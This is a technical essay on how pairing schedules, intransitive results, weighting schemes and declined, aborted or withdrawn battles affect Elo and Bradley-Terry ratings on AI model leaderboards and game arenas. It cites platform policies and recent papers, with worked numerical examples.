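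Choosing pairs from past results can also distort a small sample. Suppose two equal systems, A and B, battle once, and the arena schedules a second battle only if A loses the first. Half the time, A wins the first battle and finishes with a 100% win rate. The other half, A loses the first battle and has an even chance of winning the second, so its win rate averages 25%. Overall, A's win rate averages 62.5%, even though it has a 50% chance of winning each battle. This distortion fades as battles accumulate.

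### Three systems that beat each other in a circle

Suppose that A beats B in 70% of their battles, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%. No three strengths can reproduce these results. On the Elo scale a 70% win rate is a lead of 147 points, so the first two results put A 294 points above C, while the third puts A 70 points below C. The fitted strengths are therefore a compromise, in which each pair is weighted in proportion to its number of battles.

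If every pair plays equally often, then for each battle per pair A collects 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 wins, B collects 1.0 and C collects 0.9. Set B's strength to zero. By symmetry A is then at some value $x$ and C at $-x$, and A's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

$$\sigma(x)+\sigma(2x)=1.1$$

The solution is $x = 0.134$, or 23 rating points. The order is A, B, C, with gaps of 23 points.

If A meets C eight times as often as the other pairs meet, A collects 0.7 + 8 × 0.4 = 3.9 wins from nine battles, and the equation becomes

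$$\sigma(x)+8\,\sigma(2x)=3.9$$

Now $x = -0.142$, so the order is C, B, A, with gaps of 25 points, although every system plays as well as before. The order flips once A and C meet more than twice as often as the other pairs. At exactly twice, each system wins half its battles and all three ratings are equal.

| Relative number of battles: A–B, B–C, A–C | Fitted order | First place's lead over last |
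|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | A, B, C | 47 |
| 1, 1, 2 | All equal | 0 |
| 1, 1, 8 | C, B, A | 49 |
| 1, 1, 0 | A, B, C | 294 |
| 0, 1, 1 | B, C, A | 218 |
| 1, 0, 1 | C, A, B | 218 |

If one of the three pairs is never compared, the other two form a chain whose results the ratings can match exactly. There are three such chains, and each ranks a different system first.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, use chains like these to prove a general theorem. Let $P_{ij}$ be the true probability that $i$ beats $j$, and $Q_{ij}$ the fixed probability that the arena selects that pair. They define the final ratings $r$ as the point where no system's rating is expected to change:

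$$\sum_j Q_{ij}\,\big(P_{ij}-\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)=0\quad\text{for every system } i$$

A connected set of pairings leads to exactly one set of final ratings. But if the true win probabilities can't all be explained by differences in strength, with one strength value per system, at least two choices of the pairing rule $Q$ lead to different final ratings. The proof uses two systems joined by two chains of opponents whose leads add up to different totals. The final ratings then differ depending on whether the arena plays only the pairs in a tree containing one chain or only those in a tree containing the other. The theorem doesn't show that every change to $Q$ changes the ratings, and it doesn't limit how large a change can be.

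The same equation describes the Bradley-Terry fit, with each pair's share of the battles in place of $Q$, so refitting the whole history doesn't avoid the problem. Adaptive pairing adds a further complication because new ratings change the pairings, which in turn shifts the point the ratings are moving towards. Hamilton and colleagues link their result to earlier work in which Elo ratings failed to converge when players were matched by current rating.

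### Whether real votes follow the model

The theorem holds even without a cycle. Suppose half of an arena's users see A as 400 points better than B, and B as 400 points better than C, while the other half see no difference between the three. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Across all users, A wins about 70% of its battles with B, which corresponds to a lead of 151 points, and B has the same lead over C. Adding the two leads puts A 302 points above C, but A wins only about 75% of their battles, which corresponds to a lead of 186 points.

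*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement of this kind between speakers of different languages, based on about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. When language families were ranked separately, the top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok-4 fell to last place in the Afro-Asiatic ranking. Some of this movement is probably noise, because the analysis includes groups with as few as 50 votes, but grouping votes by language spread the ratings much further apart than grouping them at random.

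The paper also treats cancelled votes, which are decisive votes offset by an opposite vote on the same two models, as a sign of trouble. They make up 72% of decisive votes according to its introduction and nearly two thirds according to its abstract. This is weaker evidence, because two models 100 points apart would produce 72% cancelled votes even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true. The weaker model would get 36% of the votes, and each would offset one for the stronger model.

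In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) formally tested the Bradley-Terry model on results from seven games, including chess, Go and tennis, and on Chatbot Arena votes for 129 AI models. For the games, they estimated strengths from part of the data and checked whether adding those estimates improved a new Bradley-Terry fit to the rest. For Chatbot Arena, they added different information. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, the added information could improve the fit only by chance. They rejected the model on all eight datasets. For Chatbot Arena, the probability of so large an improvement by chance was about 1 in 1,000.

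With roughly 1.5 million votes, such a test can detect departures too small to matter much. The paper's prediction results suggest that these departures are small on average in Chatbot Arena. A method that tracks a separate win rate for every pair, and can therefore represent cycles, predicted the next vote slightly worse than Elo, with a loss of 0.6619 against 0.6607 (lower is better). The same method predicted better than Elo in the card game Hearthstone. Even if the average error is small, the errors for a few pairs could be large, and a few pairs can decide the order of the top-ranked systems.

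Tang, Wang and Jin also report that matchmaking in real datasets changes over time, so the mix of pairs behind a rating changes too. They warn that Elo can fail to produce a consistent order under arbitrary matchmaking, even when the players have a true order.

### Weighting each battle by its pairing probability

An arena can remove the effect of its schedule if it decides in advance how much each pair should count. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, count every pair equally. They define the ratings they want to estimate, $\theta^*$, by

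$$\sum_{a}E\big[\,g(X,a,Y(a);\theta^*)\,\big]=0$$

Here $a$ is a pair, $X$ is a prompt, and $Y(a)$ is the vote the pair would receive on that prompt. The function $g$ adds the difference between the vote and the Bradley-Terry prediction to one system and subtracts it from the other. Since each pair enters the sum once, $\theta^*$ contains the ratings an endless round-robin would produce.

A real arena has votes only for the pairs it drew. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by solving

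$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\pi_t(A_t)}\;g(X_t,A_t,Y_t;\theta)=0$$

where $T$ is the number of battles, $A_t$ the pair drawn in battle $t$, and $\pi_t(A_t)$ its pairing probability at that moment. In practice, the arena does the following:

1. It records the pairing probability when it draws the pair.
2. After the vote, it takes the difference between the result and the prediction of a trial set of ratings.
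3. It divides that difference by the pairing probability.
4. It adjusts the ratings until each system's weighted differences add up to zero.

A pair with probability $\pi$ appears in a fraction $\pi$ of battles, and each of those battles is weighted by $1/\pi$, so the pair's expected contribution doesn't depend on $\pi$. In the three-system example, the lopsided schedule has pairing probabilities of 0.1 for A–B, 0.1 for B–C and 0.8 for A–C. Out of 10,000 battles, A–B and B–C get about 1,000 each and A–C gets about 8,000. The weights are 10, 10 and 1.25, so each pair has a total weight of about 10,000. The fit again ranks the systems A, B, C with gaps of 23 points.

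The method requires prompts to come from a fixed distribution, and the choice of pair must not depend on the upcoming vote. For valid confidence intervals, Sargent and colleagues also require the pairing probabilities to converge and never fall below a fixed minimum.

The test of the weighting used real answers from ten models to about 64,000 prompts. A reward model, trained to score answers, replaced the voters. Each trial had 10,000 simulated votes, and every pairing rule chose a pair at random 10% of the time. The table shows how often a nominal 90% confidence interval contained the true rating gap for the worst of the 45 model pairs.

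| Pairing rule | Unweighted fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly pairs among the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| Mostly pairs with close ratings | 50% | 87% |
| LMSYS's 2024 formula | 88% | 88% |
| Each model in the top 30% gets triple weight | 72% | 88% |

LMSYS's formula did no harm here because it spread battles almost evenly. The last rule is a variant of a policy that Arena described in 2025. It makes a pair of leading models nine times as likely to be chosen as a pair of lower-ranked ones, so the eightfold imbalance in the three-system example is plausible.

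### What weighting costs

Weighting magnifies the noise in rarely sampled pairs. After 10,000 battles distributed equally among the three systems, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 5 points. Under the lopsided schedule, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 8 points, which the equal schedule would match with just over a third of the votes.

Larger arenas can have much more extreme weights. Suppose an arena with 50 models spends 90% of its battles on the ten pairs among its top five and spreads the rest over all 1,225 pairs. Out of 50,000 votes, each favoured pair gets about 4,500 and every other pair about four. The weighting gives the four votes for one of those other pairs as much total influence as the 4,500 for a favoured pair. Arena had a milder form of this problem in July 2025, when it introduced an improved reweighting scheme. Confidence intervals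 widened and more models tied, especially where models had few votes, as in the vision arena.

Weighting the votes cannot correct for a pair that never meets. If A and C have a pairing probability of zero, the fit matches the other two pairs perfectly and puts A 294 points above C. That lead predicts that A would win 84% of their battles, but it would actually win 40%. Nobody could find this error in the recorded votes, because they include no battles between A and C. Inclusion Arena's proximity sampling has this weakness for models far apart in rating.

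### Adding predictions from an AI judge

An AI judge can supply cheap verdicts where human votes are scarce, but its preferences may differ from people's. PP-Rank, the method that Sargent and colleagues propose, uses the human votes to correct the judge. It estimates ratings by setting the following expression to zero:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a\lambda_a\,g(\tilde X_i,a,f_a(\tilde X_i);\theta)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\pi_t(A_t)}\Big[g(X_t,A_t,Y_t;\theta)-\lambda_{A_t}\,g(X_t,A_t,f_{A_t}(X_t);\theta)\Big]$$

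The first part uses the judge's predictions $f_a$ for every pair on $N$ extra prompts that have no human votes. The second part is the weighted human equation from above, minus the judge's predictions for the same battles. The judge's predictions cancel on average, so its bias does not change the target. The number $\lambda_a$ sets how much the judge counts for pair $a$, and when it is zero, only the human votes count.

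For example, with one pair and $\lambda_a = 1$, suppose the judge predicts a win rate of 80% for A on the extra prompts. On the prompts with human votes, it predicts 79%, but people prefer A in only 70%. The judge overrates A by 9 points, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 9 = 71%. If the judge predicts individual votes well, this estimate is more precise than the 70% from human votes alone, because the large extra sample reduces the effect of which prompts people happened to submit.

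PP-Rank chooses $\lambda$ from the data to minimise the variance, so in large samples a poor judge shouldn't make the ratings less precise. In the tests with ten models, PP-Rank kept coverage at 87 to 88% and cut the mean squared error by 30 to 36% compared with weighted human votes alone. Intervals based only on the judge had a worst-case coverage of zero. The voters in these tests were simulated with a reward model, which a judge may predict more easily than it predicts people.

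The judge can also reduce how often an arena has to draw expensive pairs. In a separate simulation with four models, PP-Rank cut the cost by 53% at about the same precision when the judge was perfect. It saved 14% with a judge halfway between perfect and useless, and almost nothing with a useless one. Some human sampling has to continue in any case. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's sampling probability shrinks to zero and human votes are noisy, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can keep gaining precision at the usual rate, which is proportional to the square root of the total number of battles.

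### Scores that do not assume Bradley-Terry

Equal pair weights make the ratings independent of the schedule, but they are still a choice, and they can rank a model below one it usually beats. Suppose A beats both B and C in 55% of battles, and B beats C in 90%. The equally weighted fit puts B first because B's average win rate is 67.5% and A's is 55%. If A and B met more than 3.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, an unweighted fit would put A first. In the four-model simulation by Sargent and colleagues, one model likewise wins most of its battles against each of the other three, but the target ranks it second.

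Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, avoid treating Bradley-Terry as the truth. They define a score directly as a function of the win probabilities, and estimate those probabilities with machine learning and a correction for its errors. Their framework covers several scores, which can be worked out for the circular example:

- The Borda score is a system's average win rate against the others. A scores 55%, B 50% and C 45%.
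- Rank centrality imagines a rater who keeps switching to another system, and is more likely to switch to one that often beats the current choice. The score is the share of time spent on each system. A gets 34.7%, C 32.9% and B 32.5%.
- The Bradley-Terry projection finds the strengths whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds. It ranks the systems A, B, C, with gaps of about 26 points.

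B and C swap ranks depending on which score is used, even when every win rate is known exactly. An arena that adopts one of these scores must therefore explain what its ranking is meant to measure. The Borda score is probably the easiest to explain, though it depends on which opponents are in the arena.

These scores also need data on every pair. Frauen and colleagues assume that each pair has a positive chance of selection. They also assume that, given the prompt, whether a vote is missing is independent of what the vote would have been. A participant that avoids opponents it expects to lose to would violate the second assumption.

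### Arena's claim that its scores are unbiased

Arena's promise that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set" also appears in an earlier version of its policy, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*. At that time, a model's sampling probability rose with its score and its uncertainty.

If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the scores converge to the right values with or without reweighting. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, a post on Arena's blog, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) claim that the scores converge to the true score "when such a θ∗ exists". If the model is false, there are no true strengths to recover, so "unbiased" must be defined relative to another target. The natural one is the equal-pair target that Sargent and colleagues use. Even for that target, the theory guarantees only that the error disappears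 as votes accumulate, which is weaker than being unbiased at any given number of votes.

Arena has to weight by pair to reach that target. Moondra and colleagues do this in their analysis of Arena's votes by dividing by each pair's share of the data, a method they credit to LMSYS's 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena. Arena's descriptions of its current code are less clear. Arena wrote in its July 2025 changelog that some models appear more than others, and described weighting battles "inversely proportionally to how frequently they appear". LMArena's announcement of the released package describes fair treatment for models with fewer battles. Neither specifies whether the weights use the frequency of the pair or of the models. LMArena's minimal example for the package doesn't resolve this either, because it sets no weighting option.

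In the three-system example with eight times as many A–C battles, weighting by pair restores gaps of 23 points. One simple way to weight by model is to divide each battle's weight by the product of the two systems' numbers of appearances. This still gives A–C 1.8 times the influence of each other pair, and the gaps shrink to 3 points.

Weighting by pair would still not justify the phrase "no matter how", because some pairs have zero probability of being compared. Arena never pairs two unreleased models, and it can't pair models that were never on the platform at the same time. The scores can therefore be right for an equal weighting of the pairs that have been compared, but not of all pairs.

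The prompts also change. When Arena began counting votes from converted one-model chats in May 2026, it noted that these chats had longer and harder prompts and more coding. If one pair met mostly before that change and another mostly after it, weighting gives the two pairs equal influence, but their results still come from different prompts. Arena's claim therefore holds for pairs that meet regularly on a stable mix of prompts, provided the code weights by pair.

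## Who may decline a pairing, withdraw or be retired

Two systems may never meet because the pairing rule didn't draw them. Other battles are missing because a provider withdrew its system, a participant refused the opponent, or the platform stopped scheduling one of the two. Platforms differ widely in how far they leave these decisions to participants. Arena picks every opponent, while the owner of a chess bot on Lichess can program it to decline any opponent.

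### What a provider can refuse on Arena

Arena's policy of April 30, 2026 gives providers no right to refuse or request an opponent. A provider can only influence whether its model is on the platform, and the extent of that influence depends on whether the model is already publicly available.

The provider of a public model has little ability to decline or stop testing. Under its policy, Arena adds the model, announces it to users and collects votes until the rating settles, with no step for getting the provider's consent. Once testing has begun, Arena won't pause it or end it early, and it publishes the score when testing finishes.

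A provider can still stop the battles by shutting off access to the model. Arena removes a newly launched model from the leaderboard if its API doesn't stay accessible for 30 days. Shutting off access also cuts off paying customers, so it is an expensive way to avoid a bad score. It doesn't work if the model's weights are public, because anyone can run a copy.

Arena tests an unreleased model until its rating settles or the provider withdraws it. Arena then shares the results privately and takes the model off the platform. The provider doesn't have to publish the score, so it can test several versions and release only the best.

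If a model appears on the leaderboard shortly before its general release, the provider must promise publicly that it will be available within two weeks of the score and confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. The provider must also give Arena at least 30 days of access. If the release is late, the released model differs from the tested one, or access ends early, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

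Arena also reserves the right to retire models from battles. The policy gives three examples of when this may happen:

- The public can no longer access the model.
- A newer model in the same series is available.
- Several providers offer cheaper models with strictly better overall scores.

Under the last of these, Arena decides whether to keep testing a model based partly on that model's own rating. Arena publicly lists every retired model, so outsiders can see which ones have stopped collecting votes. The leaderboard compares retired models with later ones only through other models' results, so it doesn't show how they would do head to head.

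### The pairs that Game Arena never played

On Kaggle's Game Arena, the scheduler picks every pairing, and the procedure that Plomecka and colleagues describe has no step for a provider to refuse an opponent. Some pairs of models have never played each other in a particular game because the platform retired one of them or because one has no results in that game.

In early October 2026, as newer models arrived, Game Arena stopped scheduling six of the 39 models on its November leaderboard: Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20 Reasoning. They ranked between 12th and 36th in November, so the platform did not simply drop the weakest. Their finished battles still count and they keep their ratings, but models that arrived later never played them. Of the 6,972 combinations of a model pair and a game, 293 (4.2%) therefore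 have no battles.

Five newcomers account for most of these gaps. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Terra never met any of the six retired models in the nine games they entered, which makes 216 gaps (4 × 6 × 9). Gemini 4 Argon met retired models only in four bargaining pairs, which adds another 50. The other 27 involve three Claude models in three games.

The gaps matter most at the top of the leaderboard, because Carbon, Argon and Fable 5.2 are the three highest-rated models. Carbon is rated 424 across all games and o3 is rated 165, so Carbon's predicted score against o3 is about 82%. The two have never played, so this prediction depends entirely on their results against other models. But every gap results from when models arrived and retired. Refusals are more worrying, because a participant may refuse the battles it expects to lose.

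Another 438 combinations are missing because 13 models have no results in one of the ten games. Eleven of them lack results for poker, for which the public data end on October 8. Plomecka and colleagues compared the full ranking with one based only on the 26 models that had played every game. Just 5 of the 325 pairs among those 26 changed order, and no model moved more than two places. The incomplete records therefore do little to distort the other models' ranks, but this comparison can't establish whether the 13 models are ranked correctly.

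In September 2026 Game Arena also replaced the entries of eight models with new ones that use an updated harness, the software that presents the game to a model and reads its moves. It dropped more than 35,000 battles by the old entries from the ratings, over half of the first release. All eight models gained between 21 and 101 points, while the 15 models with unchanged entries shifted by −27 to +19. The new harness probably explains most of the difference. A platform that re-enters some models and not others can therefore change the ranking without changing its pairing rule.

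### Crashes, timeouts and abandoned games

Even when both sides have to play, one of them may crash, miss a deadline or stop responding. The arena can count this as a loss, leave the battle out of the ratings or play it again.

dev.fun, which runs prize competitions for AI agents, counts it as a loss in its card-game arena. The platform pairs the agents and sets a deadline for every decision. If an agent misses one, it forfeits the whole match, which typically lasts 25 to 50 decisions. An agent that missed 1% of its deadlines would forfeit about 22% of the matches in which it had to make 25 decisions. Its rating would depend on the speed and reliability of its software as well as on how well it played cards.

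A strict forfeit rule removes any gain from quitting a losing match, but an agent can still stop playing between matches. dev.fun limits how many matches count in a season and sets no minimum for staying ranked, so an agent with a good rating can stop playing and keep that rating until the season ends.

DuelLab's *About this benchmark* describes a much more lenient rule. Language models write programs that play unpublished games against each other, and DuelLab leaves all faults out of the ratings except clearly symmetric stalls at the move limit, which count as draws. If a program wins 50 games, loses 30 and crashes in 20, its win rate is 62.5% without the crashes, but it would be 50% if they counted as losses.

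Leaving out faults makes sense if the aim is to measure strategy and crashes are unrelated to the state of the game. If programs crash mostly in positions they would have lost, their ratings come out too high. Crashes still count against a program somewhat, because DuelLab subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each game's rating, and the margin is larger when fewer results are counted.

Chess Arena, a small site where AI agents play chess, doesn't rate games that an agent abandons before ply 10 (a ply is one move by one side). An agent that leaves at ply 10 or later loses the game. The site keeps two sets of ratings, one that counts all such losses and one that counts only those in which the agent was clearly losing when it left, according to the chess engine Stockfish. An agent whose connection often fails in even positions would do worse in the first set than in the second. The exemption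 for early exits leaves a loophole, because an agent that can identify its opponent can in effect decline the pairing by leaving before ply 10.

Game Arena handles the problem through its scheduler's accounting, as Plomecka and colleagues describe it:

- A game from a session that the platform has marked as invalid does not count towards the pair's target, so the scheduler can request another in its place.
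- A completed game with no recorded result counts towards the target but not towards the ratings. The pair ends up with one result fewer.
- An unfinished game also counts towards the target, however long it takes, so the scheduler doesn't request it twice. It affects the ratings only once it is complete.

The scheduler also puts requests involving models with connection problems at the back of the queue, and its filters can block them. An outage that the platform detects in advance therefore delays a model's battles instead of adding losses to its record.

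A platform can also use a substitute when an opponent is missing. dev.fun's *The Sandbox* describes a poker competition in which a scheduler matches bots of similar skill and brings in a house bot when no other entrant is free. The house bot never appears in the ranking, unlike Qwen2.5-Max, the substitute on Inclusion Arena.

The poker competition lets entrants replace a bot without erasing its record. A user can submit up to three bots a day, but only one runs at a time, and each new bot starts with the default rating and no hands played. The old bot represents the user on the leaderboard until the new one has played more hands. Unlike the card-game arena, dev.fun gives poker entrants a strong reason to keep playing, because a bot must play 20,000 hands to qualify for prizes, and every bot that reaches this number ranks above every bot that hasn't.

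### Lichess bots choose their opponents

Lichess is a free chess site that lets programs play through bot accounts. When it introduced these accounts, it barred them from the lobby and the pools, where people find opponents without challenging anyone by name. Bots could play only by sending and accepting challenges. Lichess also ruled out bot tournaments and leaderboards at the time, but a team on the site now runs both.

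A bot can decline a challenge and give a reason. Documentation hosted by Mintlify lists eleven possible reasons. Most concern the type of game, such as the clock speed or chess variant, and two concern whether the opponent is a bot. None refers to the opponent's strength. The sample code nevertheless turns down anyone rated more than 200 points above or below 1600, and sends the reason "generic". It is therefore impossible to tell from the reasons alone whether a bot is avoiding strong opponents. The code uses the absolute difference between the two ratings. Removing the absolute value, an easy change, would make it turn down only stronger opponents.

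In the Lichess forum thread *can someone please suggest a bot rated at highest 1200 for me*, a player complained that bots kept declining their challenges. Another player replied that bots often accept only certain settings, such as unrated games at a particular speed. One thread isn't enough to tell how common refusals are or how many depend on the opponent's rating.

A challenge's settings also affect how easily a player can leave a game. According to documentation from Mintlify, a challenger can prevent both players from aborting. Another setting prevents a player from claiming a win when the opponent has disconnected. A lost connection may therefore have different consequences in two games between the same bots.

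Bots on Lichess can choose their opponents, so the team that ranks them on the *Leaderboard of BOTs* has rules that exclude bots for "farming" weaker opponents, playing only against humans, or playing too often against other bots with the same owner. If an owner farms with one account, the team bans all of the owner's other accounts from the leaderboard too. Lichess itself bans players who manipulate ratings, for example by creating a bot to win points from it.

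To appear on the leaderboard, a bot must have played at least 50 rated games in the relevant category and at least one in the past week. Its rating deviation, which is the standard error of its rating, must be below 75 in standard chess, or a 95% interval of about plus or minus 147 points. These requirements keep bots active but don't make them play any particular opponent. A bot can play its equals and always decline the strongest bots without breaking any specific rule, although the team can ban a bot for "any other reason".

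The rules do not define how many games against weaker opponents count as farming, or how often bots with the same owner may play each other. The team used to publish its bans but now keeps them private, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it enforces the rules.

Some small arenas let an entrant pick its opponent. On MAGOS Arena, where AI agents play Connect Four, a match request names both agents. The instructions don't describe any step in which the other agent accepts, so it seems unable to decline. An entrant can also ask for a random opponent or play one of four built-in bots with ratings from about 1200 to 1700.

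A provider could also avoid comparison before any of these rules apply, by forbidding benchmarking in its contract terms or blocking an arena's access to its models. The platforms' rules don't show whether providers have done so.

| Type of platform | Who chooses the pair | Can a participant refuse? | How a missing or unfinished battle is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-vote leaderboard (Arena) | Platform | No right to refuse an opponent; a provider may withdraw an unreleased model | A pair that never meets adds nothing to the ratings |
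| Scheduled games between models (Game Arena) | Scheduler | No procedure for refusing | Invalid games can be replaced; games without a result are left out; pairs missed through retirement stay unplayed |
| Scheduled card matches (dev.fun) | Platform | No choice of opponent, but an agent may stop playing | A missed deadline loses the match |
| Games between submitted programs (DuelLab) | Platform | No procedure for refusing | Clearly symmetric stalls are draws; other faults are left out |
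| Open challenges (Lichess) | Participants | Yes | A declined challenge produces no game and no score |
| Named opponents (MAGOS Arena) | Challenger, or random matching on request | No procedure for refusing | No rule given |

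## What declined pairings do to ratings and incentives

A declined pairing means a missing result, and its effect on the ratings depends on why the agent declined. An agent may avoid one opponent. It may drop battles it expects to lose, whoever the opponent is. It may also pick opponents according to whether its rating is currently too high or too low, a practice called opponent selection. A rule that prevents one of these behaviors can fail to prevent the others.

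### Avoiding a particular opponent

If results follow the Bradley-Terry model, a system gains nothing on average by avoiding an opponent. Its other battles still estimate its strength correctly, but less precisely. A system benefits from avoiding an opponent when it does worse against that opponent than their ratings predict.

A system can gain many rating points by declining to face an opponent that usually beats it. Among the three systems that beat each other in a circle, A beats B in 70% of their battles, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%. If A never meets C, the fit puts A 294 points above C, compared with 47 when all pairs meet equally often.

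B and C can do the same. The ratings in this table are measured from the average of the three systems.

| Refusal | Fitted order | Refuser's rating if all pairs meet | Refuser's rating after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses C | A, B, C | +23 | +147 |
| B refuses A | B, C, A | 0 | +122 |
| C refuses B | C, A, B | −23 | +96 |

Each of the three systems can take first place by refusing the one opponent that usually beats it, but they can't all do so at once. If two refuse, one system has no battles left and therefore no rating, and if all three refuse, no battles take place.

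Thousands of extra battles between A and B, or between B and C, would only make the figure of 294 more precise. A's win rate against C would still be unmeasured, and it can be inferred from the other battles only if the Bradley-Terry model holds. If that win rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, a fit that weights the three pairs equally could put A anywhere from 145 points below C to 433 points above it.

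In a larger field, avoiding a single opponent matters much less. Suppose a system plays 20 equally rated opponents equally often, winning half its battles against 19 of them and only 10% against the last. It wins 48% of its battles overall, which puts its rating 14 points below theirs. Refusing the difficult opponent recovers those 14 points, which is far less than 120 but could still decide first place on a crowded leaderboard.

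Avoiding most of the field can do more damage, even when there is no circle. Take four systems with a clear order:

- W beats X in 55% of battles, Y in 60% and Z in 92%.
- X beats Y in 55% and Z in 90%.
- Y beats Z in 60%.

Each system does at least as well as every lower-ranked one against any given opponent. For fields like this, *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* proves that with uniform matchmaking and enough battles the fit gives the right order, because it then ranks systems by average win rate. If X refuses everyone except Z, while the other three keep playing one another equally often, X's 90% win rate against Z puts it 382 points above Z. W leads Z by only 277 points, because its rating is also fitted to its modest 60% win rate against Y. X therefore finishes 105 points above W, even though W would beat X more often than not. This distortion gives the Lichess team a sound statistical reason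 for banning bots that "farm" weaker opponents.

### Dropping battles that are going badly

A participant can also refuse according to the expected result. An agent might quit when its position is hopeless, or decline a task on which it usually fails. Suppose a system plays 100 battles against opponents of equal strength and would win 50 of them, but aborts 25 of its 50 losses. The record shows 50 wins, 25 losses and 25 battles without a result. The system's rating then depends on how the arena scores the aborted battles:

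| Treatment of the 25 aborted battles | Share of wins | Rating relative to opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Score as losses | 50% | 0 |
| Score as draws | 62.5% | +89 |
| Leave out | 66.7% | +120 |
| Score as wins | 75% | +191 |

No arena would score aborted battles as wins, but the last row matters because it gives the upper limit. Without any assumption about how the aborted battles would have ended, the system's rating could lie anywhere between 0 and +191. In general, if a share $m$ of battles has no result and the system won a share $w$ of the rest, its true share of wins lies between

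$$w(1-m)\quad\text{and}\quad w(1-m)+m$$

The number of battles doesn't appear in this formula, so collecting more of them doesn't narrow the range. If the arena leaves out the aborted battles, collecting more does narrow the ordinary confidence interval, but around a rating that is 120 points too high. After 100 scheduled battles, the 95% interval runs from about +37 to +204 and already excludes the correct rating of 0. After 10,000, with the same behaviour, it runs from +112 to +129.

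No one can detect the error from the record alone. A system that really wins two thirds of its battles, and whose connection fails at random in a quarter of them, would also show about 50 wins, 25 losses and 25 missing results, and for that system +120 is correct. If the arena's operators knew that half of the losses were missing in the first case, they could correct the error by counting each remaining loss twice. Inverse-probability weighting doesn't do this because it uses the chance that the platform drew the pair, not the chance that the result was recorded.

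Small gaps do limited harm. If a system wins half of its recorded battles against equal opponents, the range without any assumptions is:

| Share of battles without a result | Possible rating relative to opponents |
|---|---|
| 1% | −3 to +3 |
| 5% | −17 to +17 |
| 10% | −35 to +35 |
| 25% | −89 to +89 |

Suppose every missing battle would have gone the same way, which is the worst case. If 1% of pairings are declined, the resulting uncertainty would be smaller than the sampling error of most published ratings. If 10% are declined, it would be at least as large as the gaps between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

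The scoring rule also determines when a system benefits from quitting a battle. If the arena leaves out aborted battles, a system gains by quitting whenever its chance of winning falls below what the ratings predict. If aborted battles count as draws, it gains whenever its chance falls below 50%, so a weak system has an incentive to abort every battle against a strong one. If they count as losses, quitting never raises its rating. The rule also affects opponents, who miss out on a win whenever a system avoids a loss by quitting.

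When a model refuses to answer a prompt, it can leave the same kind of gap even though nobody has declined a pairing. Inclusion Arena deletes comparisons that include a refusal, so a model that refuses mainly the prompts it would handle badly gets a higher rating there than one that attempts them and loses.

### Choosing opponents when ratings change after every game

Sequential Elo creates a reason to be selective even when every result follows the model. Suppose the current ratings give a player a predicted chance $\hat p$ of winning, while its true chance is $p^*$. A win adds $K(1-\hat p)$ points and a loss costs $K\hat p$, so the expected change is

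$$p^*K(1-\hat p)-(1-p^*)K\hat p=K(p^*-\hat p)$$

When two correctly rated players meet, the expected change in their ratings is zero, however far apart they are. An overrated player can expect to lose points, and how many depends on the opponent. The next table shows this for a player with a rating of 1500, a true strength of 1400 and a $K$ of 32, against correctly rated opponents.

| Opponent's rating | Predicted chance of winning | True chance | Expected change per game |
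|---|---|---|---|
| 1450 | 57.1% | 42.9% | −4.6 |
| 1600 | 36.0% | 24.0% | −3.8 |
| 1700 | 24.0% | 15.1% | −2.9 |
| 1900 | 9.1% | 5.3% | −1.2 |
| 2100 | 3.1% | 1.7% | −0.4 |

*Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (Bodwin and Zhang, 2022) points out that a player's expected rating change is largest against an opponent halfway between the player's current and true ratings. An overrated player therefore benefits from choosing opponents rated far above or below it, since those games hardly change its rating on average. An underrated player benefits from choosing closely rated opponents, since those games raise its rating faster.

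Declining pairings can inflate a player's rating even when nobody is badly misrated. With a $K$ of 32, luck alone makes an honest player's rating vary around its true strength with a standard deviation of about 53 points. Suppose a player knows its true strength, plays equals whenever its rating is too low and plays opponents 450 points stronger whenever it is too high. For an error of a given size, the expected correction per game is then only about a quarter as large when the rating is too high as when it is too low, so the rating is too high in nearly four fifths of its games. By a rough calculation that treats each rating change as small, it averages about 25 points too high. Lowering $K$ to 12, the value that CoArena's live display approaches, would reduce this to about 15 points.

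A player can also stop playing after a lucky run. A post on Lichess calls such players "peaksitters" and describes how the site made them drop off its leaderboards sooner by lowering the maximum rating uncertainty it allows. That uncertainty grows while a player is inactive, so anyone who stops playing eventually exceeds the limit.

Langholf (2018) notes in *The self-justifying Elo rating system* that classical Elo encourages players to avoid underrated opponents. If a correctly rated 1500 player meets someone rated 1450 whose true strength is 1550, the 1500 player loses an average of 4.6 points per game even when playing at their rated strength. New systems are likely to be avoided for this reason, since their ratings often lag behind their strength.

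### Can a rating system remove the incentive?

Bodwin and Zhang ask whether some other formula could make the choice of opponent irrelevant. They allow any system that gives each player one number, updates it from the latest game alone and takes from the loser exactly what it gives to the winner. Let $\sigma(x,y)$ be the chance that a player of true rating $x$ beats one of true rating $y$, and let $K(x,y)$ be the total number of points at stake. A player with current rating $x$ and true rating $x^*$, facing a correctly rated opponent $y$, then has an expected gain of

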